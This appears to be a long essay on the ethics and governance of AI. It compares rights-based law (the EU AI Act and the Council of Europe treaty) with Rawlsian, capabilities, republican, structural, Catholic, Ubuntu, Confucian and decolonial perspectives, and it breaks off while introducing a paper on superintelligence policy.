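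In *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle*, Ahn (2026) turns the priority of rights into a two-stage rule. An evaluator first excludes every use of AI that falls below a minimum standard of rights, then compares the remaining options on performance and other criteria. High accuracy therefore cannot make up for a violation. The rule doesn't help with choosing the minimum, though, and most disputes about facial recognition are about that choice.

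EU lawmakers settled part of the dispute in legislation. The AI Act's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices* forbids police to identify people by live biometric scanning in public places unless this is strictly necessary for a listed purpose, such as finding victims of abduction or trafficking, preventing a terrorist attack or locating suspects in certain serious crimes. According to *Prohibited AI Practices*, a reference entry on the Act, police must normally first assess the effect on fundamental rights and get permission from a judge or an independent authority. In an emergency they can start at once and apply for permission within 24 hours. They must also limit how long they search, where, and for whom. The rules are looser when police run the same software on recorded footage.

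### Rights in Europe's AI treaty and the AI Act

In September 2024 the Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the European Union, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature. Countries that join must keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must provide remedies for violations, give affected people enough information to contest a decision, and consider banning uses incompatible with rights. Their measures may vary with the severity and probability of harm, so the treaty combines rights with a form of risk assessment.

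Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, compared the published versions of the treaty and found that the first drafts would have given people affected by AI specific rights, such as a right to see the relevant records and a right to human review, and would have applied directly to companies. The negotiators removed both features in the draft of July 2023. Under the final text, governments choose how to deal with private companies and may rely on voluntary measures. Norway has said that it will apply the treaty's principles to companies, while Ukraine has opted for "other appropriate measures". Because the negotiators met in confidence, outsiders cannot tell which governments asked for the changes. Stoyanova adds that abstract wording need not make the obligations weak, since courts can interpret it in the light of existing human rights law.

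The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. In October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan. Only the European Union, which is not a Council member, had ratified the treaty, so it was not yet in force.

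The EU implements the treaty through its *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), which has a more mixed purpose. The Act opens by stating that its purpose is "to improve the functioning of the internal market", then promises a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights, and support for innovation. Legislators chose a market law partly because separate national rules would have made it harder for companies to sell AI across borders. *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that three of the Act's bans, all on police use, rest on the EU's power to protect personal data. The other bans rest on its power to regulate the market.

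The Council of Europe's AI treaty sets a minimum, and any country may protect people further. Under the EU's AI Act, a member state may not restrict the development, sale or use of AI systems beyond what the Act allows. This benefits companies, which get one set of rules, and residents of countries that would otherwise have had weak ones, but it can leave residents of countries that want stricter rules worse off. The Act makes an exception for remote biometric identification, so a national parliament could still ban police from using it altogether.

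The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a recent amendment, gives a short example of the rights test. It bans AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, often called "nudification" apps. Its preamble states that the ban interferes with free expression and the freedom to conduct a business. It justifies the interference under the test on the grounds that the ban is set out in legislation, protects other people's rights, and covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people. Providers of general image tools comply if they take reasonable and adequate precautions. The preamble calls the restriction proportionate, but only in a single word, and does not compare the ban with any alternative. The reasoning is persuasive here because the harm is serious and the lost freedom is slight, but in a closer case a reader would want to see that comparison.

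### The exemptions for national security

Both laws make large exceptions for the state's most intrusive uses of AI. A country that joins the Council of Europe's treaty need not apply it to activities that protect its national security interests, as long as those activities comply with international law. The treaty excludes national defence altogether. The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private company runs them.

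The Act's restrictions would not apply to an intelligence agency that used the station cameras only to look for foreign spies, but they would apply to police using the same cameras to look for a kidnapper. Passengers would lose the same amount of privacy either way. The rules differ mainly because of who has authority. The EU treaties leave national security to each member state, and lawmakers relied on that provision, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24*.

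Governments could stretch the term "national security". SecurityWeek quotes Francesca Fanucci, a lawyer at the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, as calling the treaty's obligations "overbroad and fraught with caveats". In Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024), the legal scholar Plixavra Vogiatzoglou reports fears that governments will use the Act's exemption to cover border control. She also argues that the exemption conflicts with a 2020 ruling in which the EU's Court of Justice confined the national security exception to purely governmental activities. According to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, the European Commission also wants the exemption read narrowly.

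People whom AI laws don't cover can still rely on older laws. Vogiatzoglou points out that the European Convention on Human Rights, in force since 1953, has no general exclusion for national security. A passenger could therefore sue the intelligence agency for breach of privacy, but only if she found out that it had scanned her. The government would then have to justify the scanning step by step.

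### Rawls and the worst off

The rights test assumes a list of rights. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls tried to show how people could agree on the basic rules of a society. He imagined them in an "original position", choosing behind a "veil of ignorance" that hides their class, race, talents and religion. Someone who might turn out to be either a clerk replaced by AI or a shareholder who profits has no reason to favour either. Researchers have since run versions of the choice with real people, but Rawls's argument is about what it would be reasonable to choose.

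Rawls thought people would put equal basic liberties first, fair equality of opportunity second, and the difference principle third. The difference principle allows inequalities in income and power only if they do as much as possible for the worst off. The order is strict, so a government could not take away free speech in exchange for higher incomes. Suppose a country chooses among three policies on workplace AI, all compatible with the same liberties and opportunities. The table gives invented yearly incomes for three groups of equal size.

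| Policy | Poorest third | Middle third | Richest third | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No automation | 20,000 | 40,000 | 60,000 | 40,000 |
| Automation without new taxes | 15,000 | 60,000 | 120,000 | 65,000 |
| Automation with taxes and transfers | 25,000 | 50,000 | 85,000 | about 53,300 |

An economist who wanted to maximise total income would choose automation without new taxes. Even one who valued every doubling of income equally would narrowly prefer it. A Rawlsian would choose automation with taxes and transfers, because it leaves the poorest third best off. She would accept the richest third earning more than three times as much, unless taxing them more could raise the poorest third's 25,000 further.

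The economist John Harsanyi objected in 1975 that the difference principle is far too cautious. A Rawlsian would have to prefer incomes of 25,001, 26,000 and 27,000 to the last row of the table, giving up most of the gains of two thirds of the population to raise the income of the poorest third by one dollar. Harsanyi argued that people with an equal chance of landing in any position would maximise average welfare instead. Rawls replied that people behind the veil would have no basis for assuming equal chances, and that they would be choosing once, for life. He also doubted that real policies would offer such an extreme choice. His reply explains why people behind the veil would want a decent minimum, but it's less convincing as a reason to ignore everything above that minimum.

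Rawls applied his principles to society's "basic structure", meaning the main institutions that shape people's prospects, such as the constitution, the courts and the economy, and not to private groups such as chess clubs. In *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, argued that these institutions now consist partly of technology. When a court, a benefits office or a bank relies on AI to decide who gets bail, money or credit, the software helps to distribute the goods that Rawls's principles cover. Gabriel concluded that in such settings AI must respect citizens' rights, come with a justification the public can examine, and serve the worst off in particular.

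Gabriel's argument is strongest for systems that people cannot avoid. Benefits claimants can't switch to another office, so software that wrongly cuts off the poorest of them needs a stronger justification than software that recommends films. In *AI and Structural Injustice*, Himmelreich and Lim leave open how far AI is part of society's structure. Rawls's principles also apply to a whole society rather than to a single product, so they could permit a credit model that does nothing for poor borrowers if taxes and public services made up for it. A regulator who approved or rejected models one at a time would overlook that compensation.

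A more basic difficulty is that Rawls designed the theory for a single, self-contained state. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), he rejected a worldwide difference principle and asked richer societies only to help poorer ones establish decent institutions. A data labeller in Kenya who helps train an American model would then have no claim to a share of its profits under American principles of justice, even if she were poorer than anyone in America. Charles Beitz and Thomas Pogge, philosophers influenced by Rawls, argued that trade and international institutions tie people's prospects together so closely that the veil should hide nationality too. Thomas Nagel replied in *The Problem of Global Justice* (2005) that strong duties of equality arise only among people who live under the same state, because it imposes laws on them in their own name. AI adds to the case for applying the theory worldwide,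 since companies in a few countries build systems that courts and employers elsewhere rely on. But there is no world government to collect the taxes in the table's last row.

### What people can actually do

Sen, an economist and philosopher, asked in his 1979 lecture *Equality of What?* why a theory of justice should measure income and other resources when people differ in what they can do with them. If the local buses have steps, a wheelchair user can do less with an average income than someone who walks. Sen proposed measuring capabilities instead, meaning people's real opportunities to live in ways they have reason to value.

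Suppose a city gives all its 10,000 pupils the same AI tutor. For 1,000 of them it is nearly useless, because they speak a language it handles badly, have no internet connection at home or can't see the screen. These pupils have the same resource as the others but fewer opportunities. Ahn concludes that schools and welfare offices should do more than give everyone the same interface. The city might do more good by paying for connections and screen readers than by buying a better tutor.

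Sen also distrusted reported satisfaction as a measure of welfare. People who have never had much choice may lower their hopes to match, so a warehouse worker timed all day by software might say she is content. An analyst who relied on her answer would find no problem, but one who measured capabilities would ask whether she could rest, complain or find other work.

To apply the approach, someone has to say which capabilities matter. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum lists ten, including life, bodily health, practical reason, affiliation with others, play and control over one's environment. She holds that a just government must bring everyone up to a minimum level of each, and that plenty of one doesn't make up for a lack of another. In *Capabilities, Lists, and Public Reason* (2004), Sen objected to a single fixed list that theorists write without public discussion. He thought communities should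 choose and weigh capabilities for themselves, and might do so differently for different purposes.

The dispute would matter to a care home that wanted to replace most human visits with an AI companion. Affiliation is on Nussbaum's list, so it would count against the plan even if residents reported being happier. In a public consultation, the residents' families might rank round-the-clock supervision above company. Nussbaum answers that her list is open to revision and general enough for each country to fill in the details. She also argues that a theorist without any list cannot explain why some freedoms matter more than others, such as why a worker's freedom from surveillance should outweigh her employer's freedom to watch her. A list protects people whom a majority would overlook, but the philosopher who writes it may miss things that public discussion would catch. A government making AI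 policy could start with a short list and let the people affected challenge it, but it would still have to decide whose challenges succeed.

### Power without abuse

Capabilities, income and even rights can look secure while someone else has the power to take them away. Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) illustrates this with a slave whose kind master never interferes. The slave is still not free, because everything depends on the master's goodwill. If a delivery company's software can suspend any courier without giving a reason, but suspends nobody this year, a welfare analyst would find little harm. A republican in Pettit's sense would say that the company already dominates its couriers, who have to keep it happy in case it suspends them, and would give them a right of appeal and a say in the rules.

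*A Roadmap for Governing AI* (Allen, Hubbard and colleagues, 2024) bases its governance programme on a related idea, which the political philosopher Danielle Allen calls power-sharing liberalism. It starts from the claim that technology should advance human flourishing, and argues that flourishing requires autonomy, which in turn requires both democratic government and enough economic power to take part in it. One of its core values is "difference without domination", under which people may differ in wealth, roles or ways of life so long as no group gains control over another.

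Allen and colleagues accept the rights that protect people from interference but think people also need positive liberties, such as voting, running for office and shaping the rules of their communities. They therefore want governments to invest in public goods and in their own ability to steer technology, as well as block harms. They would also direct the economy towards sharing power between workers and owners. They think consumer demand can justify a product with minimal risk but not a dangerous one.

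Allen and colleagues' framework favours citizens and workers over the executives and investors who now direct most AI development. Microsoft helped fund the research network behind the paper, but the proposals do not obviously serve that company in particular. A stronger objection is that the framework takes a contested ideal for granted. Some people would happily give up a say in technology policy for cheaper medicine or more free time, and Allen and colleagues would consider that a loss. They acknowledge that their insistence on democracy is "problematic" for undemocratic societies.

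They also argue that choosing between present harms and future catastrophes is an organisational problem, which governments can solve by assigning present harms to existing agencies and future catastrophes to a new body. That works for many policies, since one office can investigate biased hiring software while another tests models for dangerous abilities. It doesn't work when one decision affects both. If delaying AI development would lead to the deaths of sick people but make extinction less likely, someone still has to weigh the two, even if separate agencies are responsible for them.

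### Injustice without a culprit

Republicans usually focus on domination by a powerful person or organisation, but the political theorist Iris Marion Young was interested in harms that nobody in particular inflicts. Himmelreich and Lim retell her story of Sandy, a single mother who has to move when a developer buys her building. She finds a flat far from work and spends her savings on a car to commute, then learns that the landlord wants three months' rent in advance. She and her children may become homeless, although everyone involved has obeyed the law and treated her decently. Young called this structural injustice because it results from how housing, transport, wages and ordinary business practice combine.

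Himmelreich and Lim's main AI example is software that American hospitals used to select patients for extra care, which Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied in 2019. The software predicted each patient's medical costs and used high costs as a sign of poor health. Its cost predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. But the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the software underestimated how ill Black patients were. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the bias would raise the Black share of the patients it automatically selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. Himmelreich and Lim misread these numbers as shares of all Black patients, but they describe the mechanism correctly.

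An engineer could fix the software by predicting illness instead of cost, but that would not explain why spending differed. Himmelreich and Lim offer several hypotheses, some better supported than others: doctors may hold stereotypes without noticing, and Black patients may live further from clinics or trust the medical system less. An official who took the structural view would consider opening clinics as well as auditing the code.

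They acknowledge that a structural explanation can account for a difference between groups, but that a separate theory of justice has to show the difference is unjust. A Rawlsian, a human rights lawyer and a supporter of capabilities could all accept the hospital findings and rank the remedies differently. The approach also spreads responsibility across many people. Young held that everyone who takes part in an unjust structure shares the duty to change it, and that people with more power or more to gain from the structure should do more. This reasonably explains why the software's vendor can't simply blame society, but a patient who wants to sue someone would do better with the rights test.

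### Are rights neutral between interests?

Human rights have a strong claim to be impartial between people, since everyone has the same ones regardless of wealth, religion or popularity. But cases involving AI count against the view, held by some, that human rights are also neutral between interests, so that governments, companies and campaigners can adopt them without taking sides.

Companies can claim some rights too. The EU treated the freedom to conduct a business as a fundamental right when it justified the ban on nudification apps, and the AI Act's preamble lists both people and "undertakings", or businesses, among those it protects. Other interests have weaker protection or none. A passenger whose face the police scan can go to court over her privacy, but a clerk who loses her job to AI has no comparable claim, because the international right to work doesn't guarantee anyone a particular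 job. Animals and AI systems have no standing in human rights treaties. Rights limit the choice between interests, but once a case reaches the proportionality step, a judge still has to decide how much weight to give a company's freedom or a passenger's privacy.

A related criticism is that a focus on rights favors harms that one person can identify and complain about. Allen and colleagues trace the AI Act's risk categories to rules for research on human subjects, which focused on individuals. In their example, judges come to rely on software for bail decisions, and the public might gradually lose confidence in the courts even if each defendant receives a fair hearing. The refusal to multiply Bridges' small loss of privacy has the same limitation, since cameras that identify everyone in a city may change how people protest even if no single scan does much harm. The Council of Europe's treaty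 partly answers this criticism by protecting democratic institutions as well as individuals, but it guarantees remedies only for human rights violations.

Rights also depend on states willing to enforce them. In 2019 Russian police used facial recognition to trace Nikolay Glukhin, who had carried a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester on the Moscow metro. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2023 that Russia had violated his privacy and freedom of expression. By then Russia was no longer in the Council of Europe and had passed a law refusing to carry out the court's new judgments. A refugee without a state, or a data labeller in a weak state, may formally have the same rights as a resident of Oslo but much less chance of using them.

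Defenders reply that no other framework has such wide formal support. Every member of the United Nations except the United States has ratified the Convention on the Rights of the Child, and more than 170 countries have joined each of the two main covenants, on civil and political rights and on economic, social and cultural rights. Such wide ratification is good evidence against the charge that human rights are merely a Western preference, and it lets campaigners hold governments to their own promises. It is weaker evidence that governments protect these rights in practice. Oona Hathaway found in *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (2002) that countries that ratified treaties often behaved no better than countries that hadn't. Beth Simmons, in *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), found improvements mainly where citizens had some freedom to organise and sue.

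The exceptions also matter for AI. The United States has never ratified the covenant on economic and social rights, so it isn't bound by the treaty that best fits the complaint of an American who loses her job to AI. China has never ratified the covenant on civil and political rights, which best fits the complaint of a Chinese citizen whom the police track with facial recognition.

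## The common good, relational ethics and decolonial criticism

Human rights, Rawls's principles and capabilities all start with the individual and what others owe her. Catholic social teaching, Ubuntu (an ethical tradition of southern Africa) and Confucian ethics start with the families and communities that make her who she is. Decolonial critics start with history, and argue that rich countries have written their own interests into principles they call universal. People within each tradition disagree, so the table gives one common version of each.

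| Question | Catholic social teaching | Ubuntu | Confucian ethics | Decolonial criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose interests count? | Every human being, now and in future; nature also deserves care | Members of a community, with close ties first | People in their roles, from the family outwards | Everyone, with most attention to people whom colonialism and its after-effects have harmed |
| What is a benefit? | Flourishing in every part of life, including decent work | Harmonious relationships | Harmony, and growth in virtue | Control over one's own labour, data and knowledge |
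| How do gains and losses combine? | Rights are inviolable and the poor come first | Dignity, group rights and family ties limit the pursuit of a larger total | Duties come before claims, and nearer relations before distant ones | Gains in rich countries do not make up for exploitation elsewhere |
| Compared with what? | A society in which everyone can flourish | A community whose members care for one another | Families and governments that fulfil their duties | Dealings between equals |
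| Who decides? | The lowest competent level, with the state protecting the common good | The community, by consensus | Capable and virtuous leaders who listen to criticism | The communities affected |

### What Leo XIV asks of companies and states

In *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV (2026) applies Catholic social teaching to AI. His letter, dated 15 May, marks the 135th anniversary of Leo XIII's *Rerum Novarum*, which defended fair wages and workers' associations in the industrial economy of 1891. He addresses it to Catholics, other Christians and everyone else "of goodwill".

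Leo XIV states his premises more openly than most people who write about AI policy, so readers who disagree with him can tell which premise they reject. He says that the Church's teaching rests on Scripture and tradition, and that people have equal dignity because God created and loves them, whatever their abilities or conduct. He names the standards he will judge by, including priority for the poor and care for the environment. He also states views that many supporters of his AI policies would reject, such as a right to life from conception. He leaves AI systems outside his scope because, he writes, they have no experiences and feel neither joy nor pain.

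Three of Leo XIV's principles lead to most of his demands. The first is the common good, which the Second Vatican Council, a meeting of Catholic bishops in the 1960s, defined as the social conditions that help people and groups reach fulfilment. Leo XIV insists that it can't be calculated by adding up private benefits. Suppose AI summaries save each resident of a town ten minutes a day but put the local newspaper out of business, and nobody checks the town council's accounts any more. Each resident may feel better off even though the town is governed worse. A careful economist would count that as a cost, so the disagreement is partly about how to count costs and benefits. But Leo XIV also makes the state responsible for protecting these social conditions, and he wants strong laws, independent oversight and sometimes slower adoption of AI.

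In Catholic teaching, the earth's resources exist to sustain everybody, a principle called the "universal destination" of goods. Private property is legitimate but comes second to this principle. Leo XIV extends the principle to "patents, algorithms, digital platforms, technological infrastructure and data". The Acton Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, observes that he ranks it equally with the four principles in the Church's official compendium. A company could therefore not settle a dispute over access to a database just by proving that it owns it. Leo XIV asks states to regulate who owns data and to look for ways of managing it as a common good. He doesn't say how much a company could still charge for it.

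Subsidiarity is the principle that higher authorities should let families, local groups and associations do what they can do for themselves. Catholics have often used it against overbearing governments. Leo XIV applies it to technology companies, arguing that in digital life the highest level "is not the State, but rather major economic and technological actors". If a company's AI tutor marks essays in 5,000 schools, for example, teachers and parents should be able to question and change how it marks, and the state should require the company to allow this. Leo's own requirements include independent checks, transparent algorithms, fair access to data and a way to appeal.

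He asks companies to check their supply chains for forced labour, from the mines to the offices where people label data. Whenever they bring in automation, he says, they should take verifiable steps to protect jobs, retrain staff and give workers a say. He is also unimpressed by efforts to train moral behaviour into AI models "if that morality is determined by a few", and wants open debate about the ethical frameworks that developers use.

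His view of work separates him from many economists. If the managers in the call-centre example compensated the clerks in full, a cost-benefit analyst would be satisfied, but Leo XIV would not be, because he thinks people develop and contribute through work and that financial help cannot be the only response to losing it. He wants protecting jobs to be the general rule, but gives much less guidance on exceptions. If a public hospital could replace 50 clerks with software and treat 400 more patients with the savings, his warning against sacrificing jobs for profit would not apply, and there might be poor people among both the clerks and the patients.

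### Ubuntu and shared data

Ubuntu's best-known saying is that a person is a person through other people. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020) summarises how the researcher Sabelo Mhlambi applies Ubuntu to AI. He argues that Western thinkers made rationality the mark of a person, whereas under Ubuntu people achieve personhood by how they treat their community, and can lose and regain it. The Berkman Klein Center's *From Rationality to Relationality* (2020) adds that Mhlambi sees the harms of automated decisions as violations of this relational personhood. When software wrongly stops a grandmother's benefits, for instance, it also damages her place in the family as the person who feeds the children.

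The idea that someone can lose personhood may alarm readers who believe personhood protects people from abuse. Thaddeus Metz, a philosopher who has turned Ubuntu into a systematic moral theory, avoids the problem by tying dignity to the capacity for communal relationships, which even a cruel person has. Gwagwa, Kazim and Hilliard (2022), in *The role of the African value of Ubuntu in global AI inclusion*, also look for common ground with individual autonomy, endorsing a version in which the community helps someone choose and pursue her own plan of life.

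In *African Reasons Why Artificial Intelligence Should Not Maximize Utility*, Metz objects to AI that simply pursues the largest total benefit, partly because it would ignore family ties. Suppose a woman has one dose of medicine that her mother needs, but a stranger would gain slightly more from it. An assistant that maximised welfare might tell her to give it to the stranger. *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, summarising one of Metz's talks, explains that the long relationship is itself a reason to save one's mother. This is good advice for a daughter, but a health minister who put relatives first for the same reason would be guilty of nepotism.

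Ubuntu differs from an individual-rights view on consent to the use of data. The University of Cape Town's *Beyond a buzzword* (2025) describes the usual model, in which privacy is a personal right and a company may collect data once an informed individual agrees. But data about one person often reveals something about others. Suppose a company wants DNA from a village of 1,000 people, and 600 agree. Their samples also reveal the disease risks of relatives among the other 400, and an insurer could use the results to raise prices for the whole village. Under the usual model, the company may go ahead with the 600 samples. A rule inspired by Ubuntu would also require the village's agreement, and the villagers could refuse or ask for a clinic in return.

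In 2010, geneticists published the genomes of four San men from Namibia, each of whom had consented. San leaders protested that nobody had consulted them, and in 2017 they issued the *San Code of Research Ethics*, under which researchers should also seek the community's approval. The San have their own traditions, so the case supports community consent more than it supports Ubuntu.

A villager may disagree with a decision made through community consent. *Beyond Abstract Compliance* (2026), which draws on Ubuntu, recommends letting individuals withdraw their data from any model. That would protect someone who refuses when the village agrees, but it would not help a patient who wants to join a study the village has turned down.

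Yilma (2025), in *Ethics of AI in Africa*, doubts that Ubuntu is clear enough to guide AI policy. He points out that a developer cannot easily turn "a person is a person through others" into a design. He also examined the AI strategies of Benin, Egypt, Ghana, Mauritius and Rwanda, and found that only Benin's echoed Ubuntu, without naming it. The consent rule shows that Ubuntu can yield a definite policy, but deriving one takes work that the five governments mostly haven't done.

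### Confucian ethics and the duty to visit

In his work on Confucian ethics, the philosopher Roger Ames writes of "human becomings" instead of human beings. In his account, people grow by living well as daughters, teachers, neighbours and friends, and nobody is a finished individual before taking on relationships. *PICACO* (2025), a computer science paper about adapting language models to different values, describes the central Confucian virtue, *ren* or benevolence, as rooted in respect for one's family. Someone who learns it at home can extend it to the people around her and help bring harmony to society.

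This can lead to laws such as China's law on the rights of older people, which since 2013 has required adults who live apart from their parents to visit or contact them often. From an individual-rights view, a lonely father may have a claim to care from the state, but a court has little justification for ordering his daughter to visit.

AI companions would make the difference between Confucian and rights-based ethics clearer. Suppose a city can afford either a companion device for each of 1,000 older residents or extra paid leave for their children, and most of the residents choose the device. A defender of individual rights would normally respect their choice. A Confucian could still favour the leave, because the device does nothing for the relationship or for the children's character. Confucius complains in the *Analects* that people think they honour their parents by feeding them, when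 they also feed their dogs and horses. An obvious objection to favouring family care is that some parents were violent, and that care usually falls on daughters and daughters-in-law.

*Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science* (2021) traces phrases in Chinese AI guidelines, such as "harmony and friendship" and "shared responsibilities", to Confucian philosophy, and contrasts them with Europe's focus on individual rights. The link is plausible, but the wording is weak evidence for it, because the Communist Party had promoted a "harmonious society" since 2004 and so gave officials a more recent source for such language.

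### The decolonial argument

*Decolonial AI* (Mohamed, Png and Isaac, 2020), by two researchers at DeepMind and one at Oxford, is the best-known decolonial account of AI. It distinguishes colonialism, in which one country rules another's territory, from "coloniality", the patterns of power that outlast it. The paper argues that AI companies and rich governments now act as metropoles, or centres of power. People in the peripheries, the places that depend on those centres, supply labour and data and serve as test subjects, but have little say in the rules.

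One of their examples is Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy. They report that it tested its tools on elections in Nigeria in 2015 and Kenya in 2017, choosing those countries partly for their weak data protection laws, and planned to use them later in the United States and Britain. The dates only partly fit this account, since Kenya's 2017 election came after the American election and the Brexit referendum of 2016. The point about weak laws is better supported, as Kenya had no general data protection act until 2019.

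Mohamed and colleagues also discuss the people who label training data for low pay, and see a colonial imprint in how many of them live in former colonies. Low wages would explain much of that pattern without reference to empire. Mohamed and colleagues themselves mention companies that use prisoners for this work, and one well-known case was in Finland. A decolonial critic can answer that colonial rule helps to explain why wages and labour laws are so weak in some countries. If the only problem is weak bargaining power, better labour law would solve it, but if past injustice produced that weakness, the countries and companies that profited may also owe compensation.

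The choice of baseline matters as much as the history. Suppose a labeller earns $2 an hour in a town where other work pays $1.50. She gains 50 cents an hour compared with her next-best job, and Mohamed and colleagues acknowledge that such work can also bring development and flexible hours. But she loses $3 an hour compared with the $5 she might have earned if she and the company had bargained as equals. Both comparisons are legitimate, though the second depends on a wage that nobody can observe.

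Trade offers the clearest example of their argument about universal principles. In 2019, leaders at the G20 summit launched the Osaka Track, a process for agreeing rules on the flow of data between countries. India, Indonesia and South Africa refused to sign because they did not think it represented their priorities. A rule that data should cross borders freely applies equally to every country, but it most benefits those whose companies can store and process the data. Others may export raw data and buy back services built on it. Mohamed and colleagues make a similar complaint about AI ethics guidelines, few of which come from Africa, Latin America or Central Asia.

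A principle from a rich country is not necessarily bad for a poor one. A ban on discriminatory lending software protects a borrower in Nairobi no matter who drafted it. Gwagwa and Mollema (2024), in *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, accept that Western values are not wrong in themselves. They object to powerful countries exporting their rules and technology without considering how other people understand AI's harms. They propose that all regions agree on the main benefits and harms first, and on shared standards.

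### What Global South groups demanded in July 2026

Mohamed and colleagues mostly recommend that researchers change how they work, for example by learning from the communities their systems affect. Campaigners have since asked for binding rules and money. The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance published their *Joint statement* (2026) on 3 July, three days before governments met in Geneva for the first United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Forum has 45 member organisations and the Alliance has 26, according to CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance*.

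The two networks argue that AI has "consolidated the neocolonial structures of development". They blame Chinese as well as American corporations, a handful of which, they write, control more than 90% of the world's AI data centre capacity. CIPESA (2026), an African member of the Alliance, published the full text with its five demands:

- An end to "AI extractivism", with precaution before deployment and a worldwide minimum standard for decent work.
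- "Common but differentiated responsibilities", a principle from climate treaties under which every country shares a problem but richer ones do more. Here it would mean global commitments to fund locally led AI in the South.
- A moratorium on high-risk systems, including remote biometric recognition and autonomous weapons, and a binding UN treaty on the conduct of multinational companies.
- Rules for data flows that respect "development sovereignty", collective privacy and communities' rights over their data.
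- A publicly owned computing network for researchers, on the model of CERN, the physics laboratory that European governments share.

The first and last demands could conflict. The networks want AI development to respect the planet's limits, but public data centres use electricity and water too. Precaution can also do harm, because delaying a diagnostic tool hurts a clinic with no doctor more than a clinic with five. The networks could reply that communities should make these trade-offs themselves. That would be consistent with the rest of the statement, but it does not settle who speaks for a community.

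### Who speaks for the community

Governments have often claimed to act for the common good. *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)* quotes a Chinese national textbook on engineering ethics as teaching that "obligation precedes rights" and "the group precedes the individual". An official could use either phrase to silence a critic, and Chinese internet users joke that a censored post has been "harmonised". *A Comparative Analysis of AI HRM Governance Approaches Across African Countries* recommends several African philosophies as guides to AI governance, including Ujamaa, a Tanzanian ideal of solidarity and collective ownership. The Tanzanian government also invoked Ujamaa in the 1970s when it moved at least five million people into planned villages, many of them by force.

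Defenders reply that rulers who do this betray the traditions they cite. The *Analects* praise harmony without sameness, and Confucian texts expect a loyal minister to correct his ruler. In 1995, judges of South Africa's Constitutional Court drew on Ubuntu when they abolished the death penalty, although they accepted that most of the public probably supported it. Their appeal to community protected unpopular individuals against both the state and the majority. Leo XIV writes that "It is individuals that matter", and that movements and ideologies are worthless unless actual people flourish.

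The Catholic Church's history shows that holding a good principle does little to guarantee good conduct. Leo XIV apologises for the Church's record on slavery, admitting that popes authorised the enslavement of "infidels" and that the Church took eighteen centuries to recognise fully that slavery was incompatible with human dignity. Throughout that time, it taught that God had made every person in his image. The traditions do contain grounds for dissent, but dissenters also need courts, a free press and a way to leave.

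A second reply is that someone will claim to speak for users under any framework, and at present that is often a company. In a submission on the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement of 2024, the Global Digital Justice Forum rejected giving companies an "equal footing" with governments because it said the practice had entrenched corporate power. Internet engineers feared the opposite and warned the UN that the draft might "mandate more centralized governance". Both dangers are real. "Development sovereignty" could help a government bargain with a cloud company, but also help it keep its citizens' data within reach of the police. The July statement partly guards against this by demanding personal data rights and a moratorium on biometric recognition. The networks have no electoral mandate either, but they cannot impose their demands.

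### What "Western" and "Global South" leave out

According to Andanda and Düwell (2024), Metz contrasts African relational ethics with Western theories he considers individualistic, mainly those of Kant and the utilitarians. Catholic social teaching is also Western, but it is no more individualistic than Ubuntu. Western governments also differ from one another. Gwagwa and Mollema contrast the market-driven American approach with a rights-centred European one.

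The term "Global South" covers at least as much variety. The South Centre, an organisation of developing countries' governments, treats AI as "first and foremost a development issue" in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). The Global South Alliance gives more prominence to holding companies to account and protecting workers in its *Priorities for the United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026). China belongs to the South Centre and is also home to some of the corporations that the July statement calls neocolonial. India, Indonesia and South Africa refused to sign the Osaka Track, but Brazil and Mexico signed it. There is also no single African ethics. Yilma argues that Ubuntu is not shared across the continent, and reports that Egypt boasts in its charter on responsible AI that the document is the first in Africa or the Arab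 world to follow the principles of the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries.

Mohamed and colleagues anticipate much of this, and warn against reducing people's lives to "West and the rest" or speaking for the oppressed. The best defence of the labels is that they describe bargaining power rather than culture. A data labeller in Nairobi and one in Manila may share no moral tradition, but both work for foreign clients who can take the contract elsewhere. Yilma's findings are therefore strong evidence against presenting Ubuntu as the African view of AI, but they hardly weaken the complaint that African countries have too little influence over the rules.

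The defence works better for some demands than others. Most governments in poorer countries would welcome subsidised computing power. A ban on remote biometric recognition would divide these governments from many of their citizens, because Southern police forces also want the cameras.

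## Recommendations meant to hold under many value systems

Supporters of these frameworks often disagree about policy and are unlikely to convert one another before governments have to decide. Some authors therefore look for advice that people could accept whatever their values. In the vector field approach, analysts work out which way advanced AI should shift a policy, whatever position a person starts from. Other authors look for principles or single policies that people can support for different reasons, or give several moral theories a share in each decision.

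### The vector field approach

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, consider how governments should prepare for superintelligence, meaning general AI that greatly outstrips human thinking. They imagine machines that could cheaply replace almost all human labour, including scientific research, and make the economy grow far faster. They assume, rather than argue, that such machines will arrive this century.

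The paper uses X for the weight someone gives a goal today and Y for the special circumstances that superintelligence would create. The function f_Y(X) gives the weight the same person should give that goal in those circumstances.

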